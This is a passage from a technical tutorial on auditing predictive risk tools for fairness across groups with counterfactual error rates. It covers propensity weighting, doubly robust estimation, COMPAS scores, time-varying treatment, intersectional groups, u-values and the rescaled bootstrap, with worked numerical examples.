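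In an audit across groups, the most dangerous mistake of this kind is to assume that staff respond to the covariates and the flag in the same way for every group. In the worked example of two hospital groups with identical patients, a poor oxygen reading and a flag each multiplied the odds of a transfer by four in group a and made no difference in group b. A logistic regression that allows the groups different overall transfer rates, but only one effect for the reading and one for the flag, settles on a compromise of about 2.2 for each. It gives these error rates:

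| Propensity model | cFPR in a | cFPR in b | cFNR in a | cFNR in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True propensities | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| Logistic regression, same effects in both groups | 0.274 | 0.415 | 0.335 | 0.197 |
| Logistic regression, separate effects for each group | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.235 | 0.235 |

The model includes A, X and S, yet it produces a gap of about 14 points in each error rate between two groups for which the tool works equally well. The balance check in step 4 reveals the error, because flagged people make up 38% of the weighted patients in group a but 50% of the group itself. The remedy is to add interaction terms, which let the effect of one variable depend on another, or to fit a separate model for each group. A small group may not have enough data for its own model.

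### Ensembles

Flexible methods can fit curves and interactions that the analyst did not anticipate. The Super Learner is one way to use such methods without relying on a single model. It fits several models, measures how well each predicts for people left out of the fitting, and combines the models in the proportions that predict best. Wastvedt and colleagues used it to combine a generalized linear model with a random forest.

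A flexible model such as a random forest can nearly memorise the people it is fitted to. It then assigns low propensities to the untreated because they went untreated, so their weights shrink towards 1 and the estimate moves back towards the uncorrected rate among untreated people. Analysts usually guard against this by cross-fitting. They split the data into parts (Wastvedt and colleagues use ten) and compute the propensities in each part with a model fitted to the others.

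Cross-fitting stops the memorising, but the error in models that assume little about the form of a relationship still shrinks more slowly than the chance error in an ordinary average. The error in an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people. Mishler and colleagues take 1/n^(1/4) as a rate that the more flexible models can reach under fairly weak conditions. With 10,000 people, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n^(1/4) is 0.1. With a million people, the figures are 0.001 and about 0.03.

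In plain weighting, an error in π̂ passes more or less directly into the error rates, because each person counts on average (1 − π)/(1 − π̂) times instead of once. If the error in π̂ shrinks slowly as the sample grows, the sampling error soon becomes smaller than the error from π̂. A confidence interval that reflects only sampling error then narrows around a wrong value, so a larger sample makes the interval more misleading.

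For this reason, Wastvedt and colleagues assume that the propensity model has the correct form, converges at the 1/√n rate and belongs to a Donsker class (roughly, a family of functions that is not too complex). They found that an ensemble with cross-fitting improved performance in practice, but they warn that it does not meet the theoretical conditions for plain weighting. An analyst who uses plain weights must therefore choose between a simple model that may have the wrong form and a flexible one that may converge too slowly.

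### Heavy weights

Suppose 50 untreated members of a group had good outcomes. Forty have no flag and a weight of 1.25 each, and nine have a flag and a weight of 2 each. The last has a flag and an estimated propensity of 0.98, so her weight is 50. The weights sum to 118, and flagged people account for 68 of that, so the estimated cFPR is 58%. Without her, it would be 18 out of 68, or 26%.

The effective sample size is a common measure of this fragility. It is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 5.4, so these 50 people provide about as much information as five or six people with equal weights.

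The weight of 50 is also sensitive to small errors in the propensity model. If the patient's true propensity was 0.96 rather than 0.98, her weight should be 25 and the cFPR should be 46%. Near a propensity of one, a two-point difference can halve or double a weight, though it would be trivial for most patients.

An analyst can cap the weights, which keeps the patient in the data but counts her less. Mishler and colleagues capped the propensities at 0.975 in their simulations, so nobody counted more than 40 times. A cap of 10 in the example gives a cFPR of 28 out of 78, or 36%. Capping makes the estimate less variable but pulls it towards the rate among untreated people, which brings back some of the bias that the weights were meant to remove. The pull is strongest in the group that staff treat most often, since more of its members reach the cap. Because a cap can create or remove a gap between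 groups, repeating the analysis with several caps is sensible.

A different response is to ask a less extreme question. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) uses incremental interventions, which imagine that staff had treated everyone somewhat less often, where Y^0 imagines that they had treated nobody. The analyst multiplies each person's odds of treatment by a chosen number δ below one. An untreated person then gets this weight:

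1 / (δ × π + 1 − π)

An untreated person with a propensity of 0.98 gets a weight of 8.5 when δ is 0.1 and 34 when δ is 0.01, compared with 50 in ordinary weighting. No weight can exceed 1/δ, and the method does not require strict positivity. Treated people stay in the analysis with smaller weights.

The paper develops this idea for predicting outcomes, and an auditor who applied it to error rates would no longer be measuring cFPR and cFNR. With δ at 0.1, the patient in the example would still have an 83% chance of a transfer. If the transfer saved her, a correct flag would again count as a false alarm. A smaller δ moves the estimated quantity closer to one defined by Y^0 but brings back the heavy weights.

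### Empty cells

Wastvedt and colleagues note that their method needs untreated people in every combination of flag and outcome within each group. If no untreated member of a group had a bad outcome, the group's estimated cFNR is zero divided by zero. If a few did and the tool flagged all of them, the estimate is exactly zero regardless of their weights, which is rarely a believable estimate of how often a tool misses people.

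Such gaps can appear even in a dataset of several thousand people. In the hospital data, Black patients made up 14% of 3,519 people, and about half of all patients were under 55, so there were perhaps 250 younger Black patients. Only those who stayed and then died or returned within 30 days contribute to the group's cFNR. The team could not compute an interval for that rate because there were too few such patients for resampling to produce any variation.

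### Simulations with known error rates

Wastvedt and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data with four groups, which made up 58%, 23%, 13% and 6% of the population. They trained a random forest on 1,000 people as the risk tool and established its true error rates on another 50,000. They then drew samples of 1,000, 5,000, 7,000 and 9,000 people and repeated each analysis 500 times. They compared outcome regression and weights from a generalized linear model, the Super Learner and the true propensities.

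All four methods estimated the unfairness correctly at every sample size when the tool was clearly unfair to several groups. When the groups had nearly equal error rates, all four overestimated the unfairness in small samples, even with the true propensities, and approached the right value as the samples grew.

The summary measure, the average absolute gap between pairs of groups, can show unfairness where none exists. Chance moves each group's estimated rate up or down, and the measure counts the resulting gaps in either direction as unfairness. Suppose the true cFNR is 0.2 in two groups, and we estimate it from 25 people in one and 400 in the other. The two estimates will differ by about seven percentage points on average. In a simulated sample of 1,000, the smallest group had only about 60 members.

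In the simulation settings given in the supplement, a flag cuts the odds of treatment to about one ninth of those for similar people without a flag. A working risk tool should raise the odds instead. The simulations therefore probably included more untreated people with a flag than a hospital would have. This would have made estimation easier for all the methods, because the weights are hardest to estimate when such people are scarce.

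In a further simulation, the researchers gave the propensity model distorted versions of the covariates, such as an exponential of one and a cube of a combination of two others. This biased the estimated error rates of the individual groups, but the summary measures came out right because the biases happened to cancel when the researchers took the differences. The researchers warn that this will not happen in general. Even when the biases cancel, they will mislead anyone who needs the rates themselves, such as a hospital that needs to know whether a tool's cFNR is 20% or 35% to decide whether it misses too many patients.

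### Outcome regression

The main alternative to weighting is outcome regression, which replaces each person's Y^0 with an estimated risk μ̂0. No person counts more than once, so a single patient cannot dominate the result. In simulations by Wastvedt and colleagues, regression did slightly better than weighting at small sample sizes, but it had the advantage of a correctly specified model.

Where few untreated people have a flag and poor readings, a regression extrapolates from a pattern fitted mostly to healthier patients. This problem is harder to notice than it is with weighting. An analyst can see from heavy weights that the data are thin, but a regression returns a smooth, precise-looking risk estimate for every patient.

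Regression can also make a risk tool look better than it is. Coston and colleagues use the score of their own counterfactual model as the outcome regression. Judging that model's calibration by regression alone would mean comparing its predictions with themselves, so it would appear perfectly calibrated. They avoid this by adding a correction based on the observed outcomes of untreated people.

### The doubly robust estimator

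Mishler and colleagues build the same correction into their estimates of the error rates. In place of each person's unknown Y^0 they put an estimate of φ, the combination of weight and predicted risk introduced with the weighting formula:

φ̂ = (1 − D) / (1 − π̂) × (Y − μ̂0) + μ̂0

Everyone starts from her predicted risk. For untreated people, the formula then adds the difference between the actual outcome and the prediction, multiplied by the usual weight. If the regression underestimates risk among flagged patients, the flagged patients who stayed will have more bad outcomes than predicted, and the weighted differences raise the estimate for the whole group. The error rates are again ratios of sums, but now over all members of group a, treated or not:

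estimated cFPR(a) = sum of S × (1 − φ̂) / sum of (1 − φ̂)

estimated cFNR(a) = sum of (1 − S) × φ̂ / sum of φ̂

A short calculation shows why the method tolerates errors. Among people with the same A, X and S, the average of φ̂ differs from the true risk μ0 by:

(μ0 − μ̂0) × (π̂ − π) / (1 − π̂)

The estimator's bias depends on the product of the outcome model's error and the propensity model's error. If either error is zero, the product is zero, which is why statisticians call the estimator doubly robust.

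Suppose patients of a certain kind have a true propensity of 0.8 and a true risk of 0.6, and the analyst estimates these as 0.75 and 0.5. Regression then gives a risk of 0.50, weighting gives 0.48 and the doubly robust estimator gives 0.58.

The product of the two models' errors also shrinks faster than either error alone. If each error shrinks like 1/n^(1/4), the product shrinks like 1/√n, as fast as the chance error in an average. Mishler and colleagues prove that the doubly robust rates converge at the speed of this product or at 1/√n, whichever is slower. An analyst can therefore use random forests for both models, as long as she fits them on one part of the data, averages on another, and then swaps the parts so that the averages include everyone. Estimates based on regression alone converge only as fast as the regression model.

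The researchers checked this with 500 simulations at each of six sample sizes, from 100 to 20,000. They took the true values of π and μ0, added noise that shrank roughly like 1/n^(1/4), and used the results to adjust an unfair tool. The doubly robust version's errors shrank like 1/√n, and the regression version's errors shrank more slowly. Because the researchers chose how fast the noise shrank, the simulations confirm the theorem but cannot show how fast a random forest learns from real hospital records.

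### What happens when a model is wrong

Boyer and colleagues compared the three approaches when one of the two models had the wrong form. They measured a prediction model's average squared error in an untreated population. This is simpler than a group's error rate but relies on the same weights and regressions. In each of 10,000 simulated datasets, about 55% of people started treatment. The true squared error was 0.211, and calculating it from recorded outcomes gave 0.207.

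| Models with the correct form | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Outcome model only | 0.212 | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| Propensity model only | 0.217 | 0.212 | 0.211 |
| Flexible models for both | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.211 |

Leaving a squared term out of the propensity model made weighting less accurate than no correction, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.004. The same weights still improved on the uncorrected AUROC. Whether a faulty propensity model makes weighting worse than no correction therefore depends on the measure.

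The doubly robust estimates were close to the truth in every row, but they were not always the most precise. When both models were correct, the weighted estimates varied most across datasets and the regression estimates varied least. When the outcome model was wrong, the doubly robust estimates varied about a fifth more than the weighted ones.

Double robustness offers no guarantee when both models are wrong, and large weights make the error worse. Suppose the patients with a true risk of 0.6 had a propensity of 0.95, but the analyst estimated their risk as 0.5 and their propensity as 0.98. The formula gives an average φ̂ of 0.75, which is further from 0.6 than the 0.5 from regression alone. Plain weighting would be far less accurate, because it would count each patient who stayed 50 times instead of 20.

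In the statin data of Boyer and colleagues, the estimated squared error was 0.086 (standard error 0.005) with regression, 0.109 (0.013) with weighting and 0.090 (0.006) with the doubly robust method. The doubly robust estimate is close to the regression estimate, but this doesn't show that the outcome model was right, since the true error is unknown and both models may have been wrong.

### Weighting or double robustness

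Wastvedt and colleagues present a doubly robust version of their method in a supplement but prefer weighting. Their main argument is that treatment decisions are much easier to model than illness. Clinicians often base these decisions on a familiar list of variables, which an analyst can ask them for, whereas illness arises from complex biological processes. If the outcome model is wrong, a doubly robust estimate depends on the propensity model just as plain weighting does. Boyer and colleagues add that weighting may also be preferable when the outcome is very rare, because the outcome model then has few cases to learn from.

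Weighting is also convenient because an analyst needs only one model and can reuse the weights for other outcomes, as long as the covariates also satisfy ignorability for those outcomes. The analyst can't always reuse the weights for other predictions, because the propensity has to include the flag under evaluation unless A and X already determine it. An auditor who compares several commercial tools may therefore have to refit the model for each one.

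Coston and colleagues accept that weighting is a good candidate when the analyst has a good model of past decisions. They prefer doubly robust estimators because in practice nobody can know whether a model has the correct form, and because these estimators allow flexible methods. Mishler and colleagues prefer them for their faster convergence.

The disagreement over whether to add an outcome model mostly reflects differences between settings. Where a hospital follows a written protocol and records every input, the propensity model may be nearly exact, and an outcome model adds work and possibly noise. The case for an outcome model is strong in a court or at a child welfare hotline, where hundreds of people decide by their own judgement, particularly with a file as rich as Allegheny County's. Computing all three estimates takes little extra work once both models exist, and it reveals disagreements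 like the one in the statin data.

### Keeping the rates between 0 and 1

The doubly robust rates of Mishler and colleagues can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as in the earlier two-patient sample, where the cFPR was 107%. Cutting the rate off at 0 or 1 hides the underlying problem, usually heavy weights in a small group, without fixing it.

Wastvedt and colleagues offer a better remedy, taken from work by the statistician James Robins and others. The analyst fits the outcome model to untreated people, weighting each person by 1/(1 − π̂). If the model has an intercept, the weighted differences between outcomes and predictions sum to zero. The correction term then vanishes, leaving only the predicted risks, which are all between 0 and 1.

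The supplement's doubly robust version has the same flaw as its regression version, because the outcome model in the denominator leaves out the flag. The numerator could therefore still exceed the denominator, making the ratio greater than 1. The denominator also loses part of its double robustness.

Both problems disappear if the analyst fits one weighted logistic regression with a separate term for every combination of group and flag, and uses its predictions in both the numerator and the denominator. The weighted differences then sum to zero within each combination. The ratio stays between 0 and 1 because the numerator sums risks over only some of the people in the denominator. Like plain weighting, this method needs untreated people with both outcomes in each combination.

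### The COMPAS scores

Mishler and colleagues applied their estimator to the COMPAS scores of 5,278 defendants in Broward County. Following ProPublica, they treated scores of 5 to 10 as high risk and scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, and defined the bad outcome as a new offence within two years. They modelled both the propensity and the outcome using random forests with five-fold cross-fitting. They used a random half of the data to construct a corrected version of the score and the other half to estimate the error rates of the original and corrected scores. The table gives the results with 95% confidence intervals.

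| | African-American defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | 3,175 | 2,103 |
| Left jail within three days (untreated) | 2,158 | 1,487 |
| cFPR of the original score | 0.43 (0.36 to 0.49) | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) |
| cFNR of the original score | 0.30 (0.25 to 0.35) | 0.53 (0.46 to 0.60) |
| cFPR of the corrected score | 0.39 (0.33 to 0.45) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.47) |
| cFNR of the corrected score | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.40) | 0.41 (0.35 to 0.46) |

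The gap in false negatives is in the opposite direction from the gap in false positives. Among defendants who would have reoffended if released, the original score missed 30% of African-American defendants and 53% of white defendants.

The paper's reported differences do not match these rates. It defines each difference as the African-American rate minus the white rate, which gives 0.19 for the cFPR and −0.23 for the cFNR. The results table has −0.24 and 0.18, and the text gives the second figure as 0.16. The two labels are probably swapped, because the differences for the corrected score are reversed too.

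The group rates are the ones to rely on because they agree with the rest of the analysis. Reversing 9% of the high-risk labels of African-American defendants lowers their cFPR from 0.43 to 0.43 × 0.91 = 0.39, as in the table. Reversing 23% of the low-risk labels of white defendants lowers their cFNR from 0.53 to 0.53 × 0.77 = 0.41. The group rates also agree with the paper's statement that false positives were more common among African-American defendants and false negatives among white defendants.

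Judges detained 32% of African-American and 29% of white defendants for more than three days. Most people in each group therefore count as untreated, and the average weight is only about 1.5. Weighting should have much less effect here than in a hospital that moves most of its flagged patients. The larger doubt about these rates comes from the short list of covariates, which no choice of estimator can make up for.

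### Treatment that can start at any time

So far we have assumed that each person faces one decision, soon after the tool makes its prediction. Often the decision comes up repeatedly, as when a doctor considers statins at every visit or a patient waits months for a donor organ. In these cases, setting D = 1 for anyone who was ever treated and proceeding as before creates a bias, even if doctors choose at random.

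A hypothetical hospital flags 200 patients with identical charts and leaves 200 others unflagged. Without a transfer, 40 of the flagged patients would die in the first week and 40 in the second, and 120 would do well. Of the unflagged patients, 20 would die and 180 would do well. The true cFPR is 120 out of 300, or 40%, and the true cFNR is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

At the end of the first week, doctors transfer a random half of the 160 surviving flagged patients, and nobody else. Of the 80 who remain, 20 die and 60 do well. Including the early deaths, 60 of the flagged patients who were never transferred died and 60 did well.

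| Method | cFPR | cFNR |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 40% | 20% |
| Never-transferred patients, no weights | 25% | 25% |
| One weight for all flagged patients | 36% | 17% |
| Weights that depend on time | 40% | 20% |

The single weight comes from the share of flagged patients whom doctors ever transferred, 80 out of 200, so each of the other 120 counts 1.67 times. But the 40 who died in the first week should count only once, because they died before doctors made any transfer decision. The 80 who survived the first week and whom doctors never transferred should count twice. Ignorability fails when D means "ever treated", because an early death prevents treatment and so makes D depend on Y^0.

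Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, describe a general method for this problem. The analyst follows each person until she starts treatment and then stops counting her, a step called artificial censoring. At each later point, the people still under observation represent those whom the analyst has stopped counting. The weight at time t is the inverse of the chance of remaining untreated through every decision up to then:

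w(t) = 1 / [(1 − π_0) × (1 − π_1) × … × (1 − π_t)]

Here π_k is the probability of starting treatment at visit k for someone who has not yet started, given her history up to that visit. A person who has the bad outcome keeps her weight from that moment, and a person who reaches the end without the outcome gets the weight for the whole period. Ignorability and positivity must now hold at every visit, and the records must include the changing facts that doctors reacted to.

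The researchers compared the weighting method with a naive method that keeps only people who never started treatment. They used 1,000 simulated datasets of 3,000 people, in which about half of the people started treatment at some point. When the assumptions held, the true ratio of observed to predicted risk without treatment was 1.00. The weighting method estimated it as 1.00 and the naive method as 1.15. The naive method overstated the risk because people who have the outcome early can no longer start treatment, so they are overrepresented among the never-treated. It also made the prediction model look better at ranking patients than it was.

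The researchers then broke the assumptions one at a time by making treatment nearly certain for some people, leaving confounding variables out of the weights, or giving the propensity model the wrong form. The weighted estimates became biased, most noticeably for calibration. They were still less biased than the naive estimates in 58 of 64 comparisons under one way of generating the data, and in 52 of 64 under another with a stronger treatment effect and more treated people. In the rest, weighting did no better than the naive method, and an analyst with real data cannot tell whether hers is one of those cases.

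Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people on the US waiting list for liver transplants. They predicted the risk of dying, or of leaving the list because of worsening health, within three years. The average predicted risk was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. They updated the weights every 30 days using the laboratory values and complications recorded by then. A second set of weights accounted for people who left the list for other reasons, such as an improvement in their health, because they are healthier than those who stay. The predictions without a transplant ranked patients fairly well, with a concordance of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

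The study measured calibration and ranking across all patients and did not compare groups. To estimate a group's cFPR and cFNR, an auditor can apply the same weights to flags and outcomes at a fixed date, as in the example of the 400 patients. Multiplying probabilities across visits makes large weights more likely. For example, a patient with a 20% chance of starting treatment at each of ten visits has only an 11% chance of remaining untreated, and would get a weight of about nine if they did. The method also relies only on propensity models. A doubly robust version would need a model of how each patient's condition changes over time, and Keogh and van Geloven call developing such a version a priority for future work.

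## Comparing groups, including small and overlapping ones

With two groups, an auditor can report one gap in the cFPR and one in the cFNR. The COVID-19 hospital study compared six groups, which form 15 pairs and therefore 30 gaps. Some of those gaps will look large by chance, and others will be too small to matter. Before calling the tool unfair, the auditor has to summarize the gaps in a few numbers and find out how large those numbers would be by chance alone.

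### Three summaries of many gaps

Wastvedt and colleagues start from the absolute gap between two groups, |cFNR(a) − cFNR(a′)|, and do the same for the cFPR. With K groups there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs. They define three summaries:

- Average unfairness is the mean of the absolute gaps over all pairs.
- Maximum unfairness is the largest absolute gap.
- Variational unfairness is the variance of the absolute gaps.

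They calculate each summary separately for the two error rates, because a missed case and a false alarm can have very different costs. Three invented sets of rates show how the summaries behave:

| cFNR in four groups | Average | Maximum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.007 |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 40% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.027 |
| 10%, 10%, 40%, 40% | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.024 |

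The average is lowest in the second row, where the tool fails one group much more often than all the others. If one group's rate differs by d from a rate shared by the other K − 1 groups, the average is 2d/K, which is d/2 with four groups and d/15 with thirty. The maximum is d regardless of the number of groups, so Wastvedt and colleagues report both. The variance is small when the rates are evenly spaced and larger when some gaps are large and others are close to zero.

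All three use absolute values, so none of them shows which group fares worse. An auditor has to publish the group rates as well. Alternatively, *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* proposes scanning for the subgroup with the most significant bias relative to the equivalent subgroup outside the protected class.

### Comparing one attribute at a time

Researchers call groups formed from several attributes intersectional. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined "intersectionality" to describe discrimination against Black women, which she argued was more than the sum of racism and sexism. Wastvedt and colleagues caution that computing error rates for such groups is not enough for an intersectional analysis in Crenshaw's sense, which would also examine the power relationships behind the inequity.

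A simpler audit would compare men with women, then one race with another, and average the gaps. To show what this misses, the researchers simulated a population with two attributes of two values each. The smallest of the four groups made up 4% of the population and the others 32% each. As in the tutoring example, every group had a recorded false positive rate of 0.1 and a recorded false negative rate of 0.2. Treatment prevented 20% of bad outcomes among treated people in the three larger groups, and the researchers varied this share in the smallest group.

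The formula from the tutoring example gives the counterfactual rates. If treatment prevents 20% of bad outcomes in the smallest group too, its cFNR is 28%, close to the other groups' rates. If treatment prevents all of the smallest group's bad outcomes, its cFNR is 62%.

| cFNR in the smallest group | Average gap, one attribute at a time | Average gap over all pairs of groups | Maximum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
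| 28% | 0.9 points | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 62% | 4.7 points | 18.2 points | 36.4 points |

The one-attribute comparison barely changes because it mixes the smallest group with a much larger one. Among people who share the first attribute with the smallest group and would do badly untreated, only 11% belong to the smallest group. The other 89% have a cFNR of 28% and largely determine the combined rate.

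The same pattern can appear in real data. Souligne and Subbian tested their FairLogue toolkit on a model that predicts glaucoma surgery. The model's observational true positive rate differed by 8 points between Black and white patients and by 17 points between women and men. Among the four combined groups, it ranged from 45% for white men to 78% for white women, a gap of 33 points. An auditor who looked only at race would have found that white patients had a slightly lower rate, but not that white women had the highest.

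### Smaller groups and larger gaps

Each added attribute divides the data into smaller groups. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluated mortality predictions for hospital patients in 30 intersecting groups. The share of deaths that the model predicted ranged from 33% to 100%, though the extremes were partly due to small groups. The paper therefore limited its main comparison to groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths. Even in a group with five deaths, one more missed death lowers the share by 20 percentage points.

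As the simulations of small samples showed, noise of this kind pushes the summaries upward. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, give a formula for the variance of the group rates themselves:

expected variance of the estimated rates = variance of the true rates + average squared standard error

Suppose an auditor estimates the cFNR of four groups from samples of 400, 400, 100 and 25 people, and the true rate is 30% in every group. The true variance between groups is zero, but sampling noise gives her estimates an expected variance of about 0.003, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Most of this variance comes from the group of 25. Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the noise from the measured variance. In their analysis of a real dataset, the gaps between groups were statistically significant before this correction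 but not after it.

### The unfairness value

Wastvedt and colleagues deal with chance by comparing the real summary with summaries from shuffled data. They call the result the unfairness value, or u-value, and calculate it as follows:

1. Compute a summary, such as the average gap, from the real data.
2. Shuffle the attribute vectors, so that each person gets the age group and race of a randomly chosen other person. Leave her covariates, flag, treatment and outcome as they were.
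3. Recompute the summary from the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times.
5. Count how often the real summary exceeds the shuffled one by more than a tolerance δ, and divide by the number of shuffles.

Shuffling keeps group sizes the same, because each vector moves as a whole. The groups are now random collections of people, so any gap between them is due to chance. If the average gap in the unshuffled data is 0.18 and δ is 0.1, the u-value is the share of shuffles with an average gap below 0.08.

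A high u-value indicates unfairness beyond the tolerance, and a low one is evidence against it. The null hypothesis of the usual significance test is that the tool is perfectly fair. A small study rarely has enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, and a developer can then present the result as proof of fairness. The u-value's null hypothesis is instead that unfairness exceeds δ, and a value below 0.05, say, rejects it. Wastvedt and colleagues say this is equivalent to a non-inferiority test, which drug trials use to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. They hope it will make "ethics washing" harder.

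The reversal is incomplete, however, because the summaries cannot be negative. If the real summary is 0.1 or less and δ is 0.1, no shuffled summary can be more than 0.1 below it, so the u-value is exactly zero regardless of how many people the audit covers. If two groups have a true gap of exactly 0.1, the estimated gap will fall below 0.1 about half the time, and the tool will then pass. A non-inferiority test at the 5% level would pass it only 5% of the time.

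Noise can also lower the u-value when the real summary is above the tolerance. If the groups are so small that shuffled data typically have an average gap of 0.12, few shuffles will fall below 0.08, and a tool with a real average gap of 0.18 will get a low u-value. A low u-value from a small audit is therefore weak evidence of fairness. A stricter check is whether the upper end of a confidence interval for the summary lies below δ.

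The tolerance is also in percentage points, so it is more lenient for rare errors. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) audits models that predict bleeding in people who take certain antidepressants. With a tolerance of 0.1, the average u-value for false positives was zero for every drug. The models produced very few false positives in any group, so the gaps could hardly have exceeded ten points. A tool with false positive rates of 2% in one group and 8% in another would also pass, although its rate is four times as high in the second group. False negatives were more common, and their average u-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.315.

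Souligne and Subbian conclude that much of the disparity may come from other characteristics, such as illnesses or medication, rather than directly from group membership. Shuffling cannot distinguish these explanations. If a tool misses more people in one group because they have different illnesses, the real gap will exceed the shuffled ones just as it would if the tool used race. A low u-value shows only that the gap is small compared with chance and the tolerance.

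In their glaucoma analysis, the u-values were close to zero despite the 33-point gap in observational true positive rates, although the u-values were calculated from different rates, estimated with a model of the outcome. The researchers attribute the near-zero values to a weak association between the attributes and the outcome, and advise against treating such a result as definitive evidence of fairness.

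### What shuffling changes besides the error rates

Groups with equal counterfactual error rates can still differ in many other ways. One group may be sicker, have different illnesses or receive more treatment. Shuffling removes every difference between the groups. The benchmark gaps it produces are therefore zero on average, as they should be, but their spread may be wrong.

In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) measured how often a standard test that shuffles group labels raises false alarms. They simulated two groups of 200 people, with bad outcomes for about 160 in one group and 40 in the other. The classifier missed 10% of bad outcomes in both groups, so it was fair by this measure. At the 5% level, the test raised a false alarm 12.2% of the time instead of the expected 5%.

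This happened because shuffling gives each group about 100 bad outcomes, while the real groups have 160 and 40. The gap between the groups' rates has a standard deviation of 4.2 points with the shuffled counts and 5.3 points with the real ones, so real gaps look too large next to the shuffled ones.

Unequal treatment has a similar effect on counterfactual rates, because only untreated people contribute outcomes, which leaves less data on the group that staff treat more often. Suppose each of two groups has 100 people who would do badly without a transfer, and the tool misses 20% of them in both. Doctors transfer 80 of the 100 at random in one group and none in the other. The error rates are then estimated from 20 and 100 people, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of 9.8 points. After shuffling the group labels, each group has about 60 such people, and the standard deviation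 is 7.3 points. Because shuffling understates how much the gap varies, a fair tool is more likely to look unfair.

DiCiccio and colleagues correct the test by dividing each gap by its standard error, in the real data and in every shuffle. This brought the false alarm rate to 4.9%. An auditor could adapt the idea to weighted rates, but a tolerance in percentage points would no longer apply directly, since the gaps would be measured in standard errors. They also describe shuffling labels separately among people with good and with bad outcomes, which preserves each group's rate of bad outcomes. An auditor cannot do this directly here, because Y^0 is unknown for treated people.

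### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails near zero

Analysts often use the bootstrap to estimate a standard error. They draw n people with replacement from the n in the data, recompute the estimate, and repeat this many times. The standard deviation of the recomputed estimates approximates the standard error of the original one.

The bootstrap is unreliable for summaries of absolute gaps when the tool is nearly fair. Suppose two groups have the same cFNR, but chance produces an estimated gap of 0.04. The gaps in the bootstrap samples vary around 0.04, so about half of their absolute values are smaller than the estimate. But the estimated absolute gap can never be smaller than the true gap, which is zero, so the bootstrap misrepresents how the estimate varies around the truth. A larger sample does not help, because the chance gap and the spread of the bootstrap samples shrink at the same rate.

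*A Simple Counterexample to the Bootstrap* (Andrews, 1997) demonstrates the problem for an average that cannot be negative and whose true value is zero. Wastvedt and colleagues cite Andrews's later article, *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (2000).

Their remedy is the rescaled bootstrap, which draws samples of only m people, with m much smaller than n. Gaps in these samples vary more widely, so a starting point of 0.04 is small compared with their spread, and the samples behave almost as if they came from a population with no gap. The analyst then shrinks the result to fit the full sample:

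standard error = √(m/n) × standard deviation of the summary across the small samples

For the hospital data, the researchers set m to n^0.85, or about 1,030 of 3,500 patients, so the factor is about 0.54. A smaller m would approximate a population without a gap more closely, but it would leave too few patients in the smallest groups.

The paper compares three kinds of 90% confidence interval on 500 simulated datasets, using 1,000 small samples for each. When the groups had nearly equal error rates and the datasets were small, only an adapted version of the bootstrap t-interval contained the true value close to 90% of the time. When the groups clearly differed, this interval contained the true value more than 90% of the time. The paper's formula probably explains the excess, because it uses the spread of the small samples without the factor √(m/n). Leaving out that factor would make the intervals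 about 1.8 times too wide for the hospital data.

### The COVID-19 model by age and race

Wastvedt and colleagues calculated the three summaries for the hospital study's six groups, using the 3,500 patients left after trimming, and tested them with a tolerance of 0.1.

The average and the maximum had large u-values, which indicates unfairness beyond the tolerance. Most of the unfairness came from differences between older and younger patients, although error rates also differed by race within each age group. Some group rates were very uncertain, with especially wide confidence intervals for younger patients who were neither white nor Black, since only 7% of all patients were in that race category.

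The paper interprets the variance's small u-value as a lack of unfairness on that measure. But variance is in squared units, so a tolerance of 0.1 is much more lenient for it than for the other two summaries. Under the paper's definition, if five of six groups had the same error rate, the sixth would have to differ by 65 percentage points before the variance reached 0.1. The paper's formula for estimating the variance divides by a smaller number, which would lower this figure, but the tolerance would still be much more lenient for the variance.

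The gap by age is also hard to interpret, because even an ideal model can have one. Suppose every patient has a risk of either 5% or 30% without a transfer, and a model flags exactly the patients at 30%. The higher risk applies to 100 of 1,000 younger patients and 600 of 1,000 older patients.

| | Would do badly | Missed by the tool | cFNR | Would do well | Flagged | cFPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
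| Younger | 75 | 45 | 60% | 925 | 70 | 8% |
| Older | 200 | 20 | 10% | 800 | 420 | 53% |

The u-value would be close to one in a large sample, even though no tool could estimate these patients' risks better. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) discusses such cases, in which a good model, fitted to high-quality and representative data, performs differently across subgroups. The gap is not a sign that the developers neglected one group. But most younger patients in danger still get no flag, and a hospital may want to lower the cutoff for them.

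### Borrowing strength for small groups

The "other" category in the hospital study combined Asian and American Indian patients, among others, whose experiences with the tool may differ greatly. The basic weighted estimator could not separate them, since a group's cFNR depends only on its untreated members who had bad outcomes. In a second paper, Wastvedt and colleagues therefore rewrote the group rate in terms of the overall rate:

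cFNR(a) = cFNR × P(A = a | Y^0 = 1, S = 0) / P(A = a | Y^0 = 1)

This follows from the rules of probability and requires no assumption. Suppose the tool misses 30% of everyone who would do badly untreated. A group makes up 4% of the people who would do badly and 6% of those the tool misses. The group's cFNR is then 30% × 0.06/0.04 = 45%. The same formula works for the cFPR, using the people who would do well untreated and those among them whom the tool flags.

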